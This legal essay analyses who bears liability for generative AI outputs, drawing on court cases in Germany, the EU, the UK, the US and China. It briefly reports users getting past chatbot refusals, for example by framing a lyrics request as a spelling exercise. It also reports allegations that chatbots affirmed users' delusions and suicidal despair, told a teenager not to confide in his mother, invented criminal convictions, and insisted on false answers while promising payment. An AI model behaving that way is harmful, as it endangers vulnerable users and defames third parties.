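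OpenAI disagreed, pointing out that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times. The lawyers had also set up customised versions of ChatGPT as experts on song lyrics, with a note saying that the chatbot knew every lyric and could reproduce it correctly and in full. OpenAI said this meant the model was no longer responding neutrally. Since the judges still called the prompts simple, trying them a few times and telling the model it is an expert on lyrics are probably not enough to shift responsibility to the user.

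The judgment suggests that responsibility depends partly on how much of the content the user supplies. If a user types the first verse of "Atemlos" and asks for the second, the second verse still comes from OpenAI's training, so OpenAI should remain responsible for it. If a user pastes in the whole song and asks the model to repeat it, the model is much more like a recorder, because the user has supplied everything. The Ultraman cases in China are closer to this second situation because they involve material that users uploaded.

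A user might also supply no lyrics but work hard to get them, for example by disguising the request as a spelling exercise after ChatGPT refuses to give the song. That is provocation in the ordinary sense, and the user is more to blame, as xAI says of the man who got past Grok's safeguards. But the trick works only because the model contains the song, which was the judges' main reason for holding OpenAI responsible. Treating both as responsible would be more consistent than saying that control has passed from OpenAI to the user. German criminal law recognises joint offenders, but they normally act on a common plan, and a user who evades a safeguard has no such plan with the provider.

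The exception applies only to the output. If the memorised lyrics are a copy, OpenAI made that copy before any user prompted the model, so no prompt can shift responsibility for it to the user. A provider might still cite provocation to dispute the evidence of memorisation. The judges inferred memorisation because the model's answers to simple prompts matched the original lyrics. That inference would have been weaker if the prompts had contained half the song.

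If German judges extended this reasoning to libel, they would find that the provider controlled the invented fraud conviction in Anna's review of Peter Holt, but not the accusation she supplied.

### Like Company v. Google: asking for a particular article

The EU's Court of Justice is considering a similar question in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites. It sued Google in Budapest over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, which can retrieve web pages before it replies. EU law gives press publishers a right of their own, related to copyright, over the online use of their publications.

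The prompt in the case left little doubt about what the user wanted. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) says that Like Company asked Gemini to summarise, in Hungarian, an article from a named site about the singer Kozsó's plan to put dolphins in a lake. Gemini did so accurately and in detail.

The last of the four questions the Hungarian court sent to Luxembourg is whether a chatbot provider has made a copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of an article and the chatbot's answer displays some or all of that article. The legal directory IP STARS summarizes the question as whether a provider should be liable for an output based on the user's instructions. It adds that users may deliberately seek a copy of a protected work.

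Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls the case the Court's first on generative AI and identifies two complaints by publishers: that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace them.

He would let a chatbot repeat the facts in an article, because the law protects only the way the publisher expressed them. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), an answer can infringe if it reuses that expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. How the chatbot got the article also matters, particularly if it circumvented a paywall. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, asks whether Like Company's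 claim would pass this test. The claim over the dolphin article may well fail, since Bonadio describes the answer as a summary of the article's key information. But Google funded Bonadio's study, and the Hungarian court would have to compare the wording for itself.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if using articles in this way is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. Neither condition depends on how the user worded the prompt, so naming a particular article would not by itself make the user responsible instead of Google.

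Szpunar's approach differs from that of the Munich judges, who refused to borrow tests that EU law had developed for platforms. They reasoned that those tests extend liability to companies that participate indirectly, whereas OpenAI had infringed directly. They added that OpenAI would fail the tests anyway, partly because it had known about memorisation since at least 2021. Under Szpunar's approach, a provider with good safeguards might escape liability even when a simple prompt produces a copy, provided that copying is not inherent in its business, and a provider with poor safeguards might be liable even when the user provoked the output.

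Szpunar's version would probably be easier to apply, because a court can test a filter, whereas deciding whether a prompt is simple or provocative is largely a matter of impression. But the phrase about the business model creates a difficulty, because a publisher could argue that copying is built into the business of a chatbot that retrieves articles to answer questions about the news, however good its filters are.

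In his opinion, Szpunar asks the Court to leave aside the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But he thinks EU law's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, generally permits training. The Munich judges had refused to apply that exception to lyrics memorised in a model. If the Court agreed with Szpunar, OpenAI could have a better defence for the copies in its models, but not obviously for those in its outputs.

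His opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began their deliberations after he delivered it, and the case was still before them on 16 November, according to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026). The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, has urged them to be cautious.

### A watermark nobody asked for

A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court rejected the same defence in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a trade mark case. Stability's image model, Stable Diffusion, had sometimes produced pictures with distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Stability argued that users generated the pictures through their prompts, so any use of the trade marks was by the users.

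Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The watermarks appeared because Stability had trained the model on watermarked photographs, and a user had no control over that. She found some infringement, but only by early versions of the model, and called her findings extremely limited in scope. On copyright she differed from the Munich court, deciding that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs.

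Her answer on trade marks is easy to accept because hardly anyone wants a watermark across a picture. The Munich case is harder because a person who asks for the lyrics of "Atemlos" does want them.

### The American rule about pressing the button

American copyright law starts from a principle more favourable to providers. Direct infringement requires volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must have caused the copying. The rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a 1995 case in California. A critic of Scientology had posted the church's writings to an online discussion group, and Netcom's computers copied them automatically, as they did every message. Judge Ronald Whyte held that Netcom had not infringed directly, because direct infringement required "some element of volition or causation".

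In 2008 the Second Circuit applied the rule to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programmes on its own servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. The judges said that asking an employee to copy something is different, because the employee chooses to do it, whereas a machine carries out commands automatically.

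On this reasoning, typing the name of a song looks like pressing record, because the user chooses the work and the model responds automatically. But the Second Circuit also contrasted Cablevision's recorder with video on demand, where the company selects the programmes available. Justice Antonin Scalia developed the contrast in a 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, writing that video-on-demand services also respond automatically but differ because they "choose the content."

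A chatbot falls somewhere between the recorder and video on demand. OpenAI did not put "Atemlos" in a catalogue, as a film service does with its titles, and would prefer that its model not recite the song. But the lyrics came from training that OpenAI carried out. The user did not point the model at a copy of the song, as Cablevision's customers pointed the recorder at a broadcast. This makes the comparison with video on demand somewhat stronger, and an American court that accepted it could reach the same result as the Munich court.

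If a court decided that only the user had made the copy, the rightsholder would need another claim against the AI provider, usually contributory liability, which holds a company responsible for someone else's infringement. The US Supreme Court sharply narrowed that liability in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' piracy, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion in 2019.

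In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Knowing that some subscribers infringe is not enough. A rightsholder can show intent by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and internet access has substantial lawful uses, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, the ruling could also affect generative AI services.

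All the justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that she would have kept an older rule under which a company could also be liable for materially contributing to an infringement. That rule is separate from the material contribution test in Section 230 cases, despite the shared name.

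In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, let *The New York Times* and other newspapers continue with a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI over users who got ChatGPT to reproduce articles. He relied on allegations that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, of such infringement. *Cox* weakens that argument, because the newspapers would now need evidence of intent. OpenAI had also accused the *Times* of using deceptive prompts to obtain its examples, much as it later accused GEMA of provoking the lyrics.

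Together, the two American rules could leave a rightsholder able to sue only individual users. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so its provider would rarely be liable under the *Cox* standard, unless perhaps it advertised the chatbot as a way to get free lyrics. Vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement it could have stopped, would not help the rightsholder much either. The appeal court in *Cox* rejected that claim because subscribers paid the same fee whether they infringed or not, and many chatbot users also pay a flat fee. So American cases over outputs may depend heavily on whether courts treat the provider as a direct infringer.

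### If the user is not the author, can she be the only infringer?

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on whether people can own copyright in what AI generates. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over an output to make them its authors. One of its examples was a picture that Gemini had made from a prompt describing a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the stray human hand holding the newspaper in the picture.

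This suggests an argument against providers who blame their users. If a user has too little control over an output to be its author, she surely has too little to be the only person responsible when it infringes. The argument is especially attractive against a company that says, as OpenAI did in Munich, that its users steer a creative process.

It fails as a strict rule, though, because infringement requires only copying, without the original contribution that authorship requires. Someone who photocopies a novel makes the copy without becoming the author of anything. The Second Circuit held that Cablevision's customers had made the recordings, although they were not the authors of the programmes they recorded.

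The argument is stronger if it depends on what the prompt left open. A request for the words of "Es schneit", another of GEMA's nine songs, leaves no creative choices to the model, since only one answer is correct. The user has chosen the work to be copied, so the fact that she isn't the author of the output is little evidence of who copied it. But if she asks for a new children's song about snow and the model produces the chorus of "Es schneit", she chose only the subject, and the protected words came from the model. The Copyright Office's reasoning applies well here, because she had no more control over the copying than over the stray hand.

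The Office also considered whether revising a prompt again and again makes a user an author. It thought not, because the user still cannot control how the model turns each prompt into an output. By analogy, GEMA's repeated attempts gave its lawyers more chances of obtaining the lyrics but no control over the text. The Office takes a different view of someone who uploads her own drawing and can still recognise it in the result. If the drawing belongs to somebody else, she bears more of the responsibility by the same reasoning.

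### Who accesses a website when an AI agent does the browsing?

The answer is clearer under American hacking law, and it favours the provider. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar Californian law. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off the site.

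On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. The judges said that when someone gives the agent a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win these claims against Perplexity, but the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and did not end the case.

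Perplexity's assistant needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, quotes the judges' description of how it operates. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. The Munich court might have concluded from those instructions that Perplexity controlled the act.

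The difference comes from the laws involved. Liability under the hacking statute depends on who accessed a computer, and EFF, which filed a brief in the case, argues that the user operates the browser and Perplexity itself does not access Amazon. Copyright liability depends on who made a copy, and GEMA could point to lyrics that had come out of OpenAI's model. A ruling that the user accessed a website therefore does not decide who wrote what the agent typed there. If Anna told an agent to log in to the review site and post a complaint about Holt, she would be accessing the site, but the provider could still be responsible if its model added a claim that Holt had been convicted of fraud.

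The same court had been stricter in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. It held that a website can withdraw a company's permission to access the site even if users have willingly given that company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. A provider whose own computers log in to a customer's account may therefore still be the one accessing it.

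Neither case fits an agent that accesses a system its user never asked it to access. An Amazon customer who asks an agent to find a kettle intends it to enter her account and look at kettles. If it breaks into a supplier's database to compare prices, she has not intentionally accessed that database, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's provider has.

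## The Ultraman cases in China: user material kept and reused

In *GEMA*, OpenAI had trained its own models on the lyrics they reproduced. On an image service in Hangzhou, China, users did part of the training by uploading pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction franchise. Other users then used the result of that training to generate new pictures of him. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* names Xinchuanghua as the copyright holder and Shuimu as the company that ran the service. Xinchuanghua sued on 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning a similar case in Guangzhou against a company whose service drew Ultraman when someone typed his name.

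### Guangzhou: a picture on request

The Guangzhou company offered a chatbot and a drawing tool, and any prompt containing "Ultraman" could produce a picture of the character, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* notes that the claimant itself wrote the prompts for the disputed pictures. GEMA's lawyers later did the same in Munich.

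The Guangzhou Internet Court held the company directly liable. Mondaq's *China Issues Landmark Ruling on Copyright Infringement Involving AI Generated Images* explains that the company had copied Ultraman without permission and, where a picture gave him new features, had also adapted him. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and adopt technical measures to stop users from generating infringing pictures. Hogan Lovells adds that the court expected the company to provide a complaints channel, warn users about copyright and prominently label AI-generated pictures. According to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, the judges asked only for "reasonable and affordable" care because they did not want to overburden a young industry.

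### How a LoRA works

The Hangzhou users trained a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to an existing model. An image model contains billions of numbers that determine what it draws, and changing all of them for one character would be slow and expensive. A LoRA leaves those numbers unchanged and adds a set of corrections.

Suppose one part of the model is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. The LoRA stores its corrections to that table as two much smaller tables, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the software adds to the original. Training changes only the small tables, until the model's pictures resemble the uploaded ones. The finished file is small enough to share easily. It makes the model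 draw what the uploaded pictures have in common, but it does not contain the pictures themselves.

China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) describes how this worked on Shuimu's platform. A user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and published the LoRA. Anyone else could then select a base model, add the LoRA and type a prompt. Users of a LoRA can each make new pictures of Ultraman in scenes the uploader never thought of, without having a picture of him themselves, whereas visitors to a website that stores an uploaded picture all see the same one.

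### Uploader, later user and platform

The uploader chose the pictures and decided to share the LoRA trained on them, but did not request any of the later outputs. The later user requested a particular output and decided whether to publish it, but had not trained the model to draw Ultraman. Shuimu, the only party Xinchuanghua sued, supplied the base models, kept the LoRA and offered it to everyone.

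On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that Shuimu was liable for helping its users infringe, but had not infringed directly, because there was no evidence that it had provided the infringing works jointly with them. This differs from the Guangzhou result partly because users had supplied the character. The Hangzhou court was also considering a different right, the right to make a work available online, while the Guangzhou court found violations of the rights to copy and adapt it. If Xinchuanghua had relied on copying in Hangzhou, the judges would have had to decide who makes the copy when a platform's computers draw the picture.

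Hogan Lovells point out that the court did not divide responsibility between the platform and its users. They argue that if users contribute enough to own the copyright in an output, it would be unreasonable to make the platform bear most of the liability for it. The later user's responsibility also depends on what he does with the picture. According to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*, the court accepted that people may lawfully use the character for study, research or their own enjoyment.

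### Why the platform was at fault

Shuimu argued that it provided neutral tools built on open-source models, that its users supplied all the training pictures, and that it was protected by China's "safe harbour" for platforms, a rule much like the EU's hosting exemption. The judges agreed that Shuimu had no general duty to check uploads and outputs in advance, but they found it at fault over Ultraman.

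They thought it should have known about the infringement. Ultraman is famous, and pictures of him appeared on the homepage under "Recommendations" and in a category called "IP Works". The LoRA's cover image also showed him.

The judges accepted that AI outputs are normally random, but a LoRA trained on Ultraman produces Ultraman reliably. Shuimu could therefore foresee what people would make with the LoRA, and could stop them by removing one file. This part of the ruling matters most for other systems that keep what users supply, because their providers can no longer claim that the material reappeared by accident.

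The company's financial gain also counted against it, since it sold memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. The membership fees seem weak evidence of fault, because members also paid for lawful uses and eBay could take a percentage of each sale in Europe without losing its exemption from liability. The rewards are better evidence, because they encouraged users to share models, which spread the infringement.

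Shuimu had done little to prevent infringement before the lawsuit. It stated in its terms that it would not review user uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show that it offered an easily visible way to complain. After Xinchuanghua sued, Shuimu blocked some material and began checking for infringement. The judges concluded from this that it could have done so earlier. The drawback of this reasoning is that a company that fixes a problem promptly creates evidence against itself.

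The court ordered Shuimu to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what Xinchuanghua had asked for, and to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs. It refused to order the removal of everything connected with Ultraman. Users had been able to download the LoRAs, so deleting them from the platform could not stop anyone who already had a copy from using it.

Xinchuanghua appealed, mainly because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the original ruling on 30 December 2024, reasoning that copyright law already dealt with the infringement and that Shuimu's business was not designed to gain an unfair advantage. It treated the measures Shuimu took after the lawsuit as a sign of good faith. The same court was less forgiving of two AI companies that had mass-produced fake product endorsements on a social media platform, and ordered them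 to pay the platform 100,000 yuan, as Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*.

In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai ruled on a dispute over Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court held the user directly liable but found no fault by the platform, which had a complaints system and copyright clauses in its user agreement. Shuimu had relied on similar precautions, so the prominence of Ultraman on its homepage may explain the different result. The Shanghai judgment was not yet public when Chambers described it.

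A chatbot that stores Anna's accusation against her builder, Peter Holt, and repeats it to other customers keeps user material in a similar way. Its provider could hardly call the repetition random. Anyone at Shuimu could recognise Ultraman, but nobody at the chatbot's provider would know that Holt had returned the deposit, so his case would depend more on whether he had complained. Once he complained, the provider could simply delete the stored note.

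### A chatbot promises 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach to fault in a false-information case that it publicised in January 2026. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2025 a man named Liang used a chatbot to research a university for his sibling's application. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus and insisted that it was correct. When Liang produced contrary evidence, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed his claim and neither side appealed, according to Sixth Tone.

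The chatbot's promise did not bind the company because a contract requires someone with legal capacity to express an intention to be bound, and a chatbot has no legal status of its own. The promise could have bound the company only if the company had used the chatbot to make it, and Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the company had not authorised the chatbot to make any promises. A shop that lets a chatbot settle refund claims would find it harder to argue that it wasn't bound, because it would have given the chatbot that task.

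Liang also had to prove that the company was at fault. Chinese law holds manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, but the judges treated the chatbot as a service. They distinguished between illegal content, which a provider must screen strictly, and ordinary mistakes. CFi.CN's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), a reposted *Workers' Daily* article, explains that no law clearly required the company to guarantee the accuracy of ordinary information, that existing technology could not check every answer, and that the company had warned its users. Liang had not shown any real harm either. He discovered the mistake during the conversation, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if someone missed a university place because of a false answer.

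### When the false statement is about someone else

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had a better claim. In September 2024 he searched for himself on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its AI answer included a false statement that a court had sentenced him to three years in prison, along with a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. According to CFi.CN, the invented crime was causing an explosion. He complained repeatedly, but the story never completely disappeared.

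Baidu argued that such inventions are unforeseeable and that the law should treat its technology as neutral. It lost at trial and on appeal. The Nanjing court held that Baidu had processed the information and displayed it publicly, so it was a producer and publisher of content and owed a higher duty of care. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's AI summaries. However, Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that Li got none of the compensation he sought, including 150,000 yuan for lost work, because the technology was young and Baidu had taken steps to correct the problem. Baidu had to apologise in writing, but an apology would do little to make up for the customers Holt has lost.

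Users who publish AI text can be liable too. In the Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), a man had asked an AI model for a video script about a livestreamer's death and told it to add details from news reports. He read the script out in a video without checking it, including a claim that the livestreamer's team had pushed him to keep broadcasting although a doctor had told him to rest. The court ordered the man to apologise to the agency that employed the livestreamer and pay some compensation, because he should have checked the claims.

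### The 2026 guidance and the weight of these rulings

None of these judgments binds other Chinese courts the way an American appeal ruling binds the trial courts below it. Chinese judges decide cases under statutes and the Supreme People's Court's formal interpretations, and treat earlier judgments mainly as persuasive. Calling the Ultraman and chatbot rulings "precedents" therefore overstates their legal force, but not necessarily their influence. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) describes how the Supreme People's Court reviewed earlier cases before issuing guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. The guidance has more authority than any of the judgments, although it is a policy document and not a formal interpretation.

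The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) makes fault the standard for liability unless a statute provides otherwise. A provider is liable for model output that harms someone's reputation or privacy if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who maliciously induces a harmful output is liable for it, and the provider can be liable as well if it ignores a notice. Zhou Jiahai, a senior official at the court, explained in CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every output in advance.

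This standard seems more lenient than the one in Nanjing, where the court based Baidu's higher duty on its role as a publisher. Baidu would probably have lost under either standard, since Li had complained. A provider may also be liable without a complaint if the infringement is obvious. People's Court Daily reports that the court's judicial committee would not rule out applying a Civil Code article under which a platform shares liability if it knew, or should have known, that a user was infringing someone's rights. That article fits the Ultraman LoRA well but is harder to apply to an invented prison sentence, because it requires a user who has done something wrong, and Li had only searched for his own name.

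The guidance treats copyright separately. Courts must match responsibility to each party's control and duty of care. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu, 2026) lists the factors, including who "fed" the model its training data, what precautions each party took and who profited. This would let a court distinguish a LoRA's uploader from the platform that kept it. A developer that denies infringement must also produce evidence of how it trained its model, because outsiders cannot get that evidence.

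The drafters could not agree whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, so they left the question open. CMS describes the Hangzhou Ultraman ruling as China's first to treat such training as fair use. Hogan Lovells reads it more cautiously, concluding that fair use could apply in theory. That reading is safer while the Supreme People's Court remains undecided.

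## Chatbots that reinforce a user's beliefs: the injury and death lawsuits

A chatbot can repeat a user's beliefs back to them, in a more confident form, for months. Several American families have filed lawsuits alleging that this contributed to a death. In most of these cases, the person who typed the prompts is also the victim. The alleged harm built up over many exchanges, so a court cannot decide who is responsible simply by identifying who wrote one false sentence.

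The public knows these conversations mainly through the families' complaints, which quote the worst parts. None of the first three disputes described here has led to a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, started using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the app presented itself as a real person and even a lover, and that his mental health soon declined severely. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes the allegation that Setzer fell in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, having arguably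 taken the chatbot's replies as encouragement to do so. The encouragement may therefore have depended partly on how a distressed boy read an ambiguous reply.

In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised a memory feature that she said captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

She sued the company, its two founders and Google for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing, among other claims. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because she did not consider the company's conduct outrageous enough.

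Google did not run Character.AI, but Conway allowed the claim that it had made a component of the product to proceed, since the underlying model allegedly came from Google. She also thought Google might have known of the danger, because its employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Goldman replies that she could not yet consider what either company had done about that warning. He also fears that any firm that licenses out a model could become strictly liable for what others build with it.

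A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had settled with Garcia before trial, and they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement "in principle". *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the court documents gave no terms and that judges still had to approve the settlements.

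### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. According to his parents' complaint, he later told it about his anxiety and then about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "became his closest confidant". His parents say it validated his despair, advised him not to confide in his mother and gave him harmful information when it should have directed him to help.

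They also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That total presumably includes replies that urged him to call a helpline, so it is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed his "misuse" of it. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

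*Raine* is now one of many cases. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 13 suits so they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Most of the users in the early cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight suits, of which five involved deaths and two involved minors.

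The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026. Charbel Habib, an engineer in Lebanon, had joined over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Habib alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas that Mathias had not raised. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). If his account is right, ChatGPT's conduct in this part of the case was closer to introducing ideas than to agreeing with the user's, because Mathias did not ask for those ideas by mentioning a book.

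### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their Connecticut home, and then killed himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months. He already suspected that his family was spying on him when he started using it, according to the lawsuit that his estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, filed that December.

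Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes her complaint, in which she says ChatGPT "created and expanded on a delusional world" that he was "more than ready to believe". In a similar case in the state court, the bank that manages Adams's estate says the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions.

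The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Soelberg's mother had become annoyed when he switched off a printer they shared, and that ChatGPT told him her reaction was consistent with someone protecting a surveillance device. Soelberg was already suspicious when he described the quarrel, but ChatGPT's reply turned his mother's ordinary irritation into evidence against her.

Both estates allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Adams's case is among the coordinated suits in San Francisco, while Lyons's is in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the state case as covering the killing and the federal case as covering the suicide. OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss Lyons's case while the state case proceeded, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April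 2026. He reasoned that, although the cases share many facts, a chatbot might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, and OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

Adams never typed a prompt. Her son was the user, so any argument that the user consented, was careless or broke the terms of use applies to him and does not reduce the wrong done to her.

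### Suing over the design instead of the words

In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, considering safer alternatives. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not adequately disclose a risk it knew or could have known about. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

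These claims suit harm caused by a pattern of replies. They also help the families overcome defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Courts have often relied on the First Amendment to reject suits that blamed a song, film or game for a death, because the claimants were asking them to punish ideas.

The usual argument for avoiding Section 230 comes from *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision. Three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin in 2017, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that put the user's speed on a photograph. Their parents alleged that many users thought the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The judges held that the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, and that Snap could have met its duty without changing anything its users posted. They added that the parents could not have sued over other people's pictures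 of fast driving.

Lawyers for young people who say that social media harmed them have built on this. In October 2023 a California state judge dismissed their product liability claims but let their negligence claim proceed, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records. The following month a federal judge examined each alleged defect separately in *Order granting and denying in part* (2024). She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 protected recommending adults' accounts to children.

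The design claims won twice in 2026. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable over allegedly addictive features. On 10 April, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to apply Section 230 to the state's suit over Instagram. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) explains that the judges read the law as preventing liability for publishing someone else's content, while the state was suing over features that Meta had built. Many courts elsewhere still read the statute more broadly. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes the California verdict as a jury applying "product liability logic to algorithmic design". The logic is similar, but the judge in that case had already removed the formal product liability claims, so the verdict does not establish that an app is a product.

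Meta replies that the harm still comes from content. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, it asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict on the grounds that the young woman who sued was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms. Goldman makes the same objection to the *Garcia* ruling, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strong when the defect is an endless feed, because a feed without posts would not hold anyone's attention.

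The objection that the harm came from content helps a chatbot company less under Section 230, because most of that content was the company's own output, which a court is unlikely to treat as information from someone else. Quinn Emanuel observes that many chatbot disputes are proceeding on theories that do not depend on Section 230. The objection is more useful under the First Amendment.

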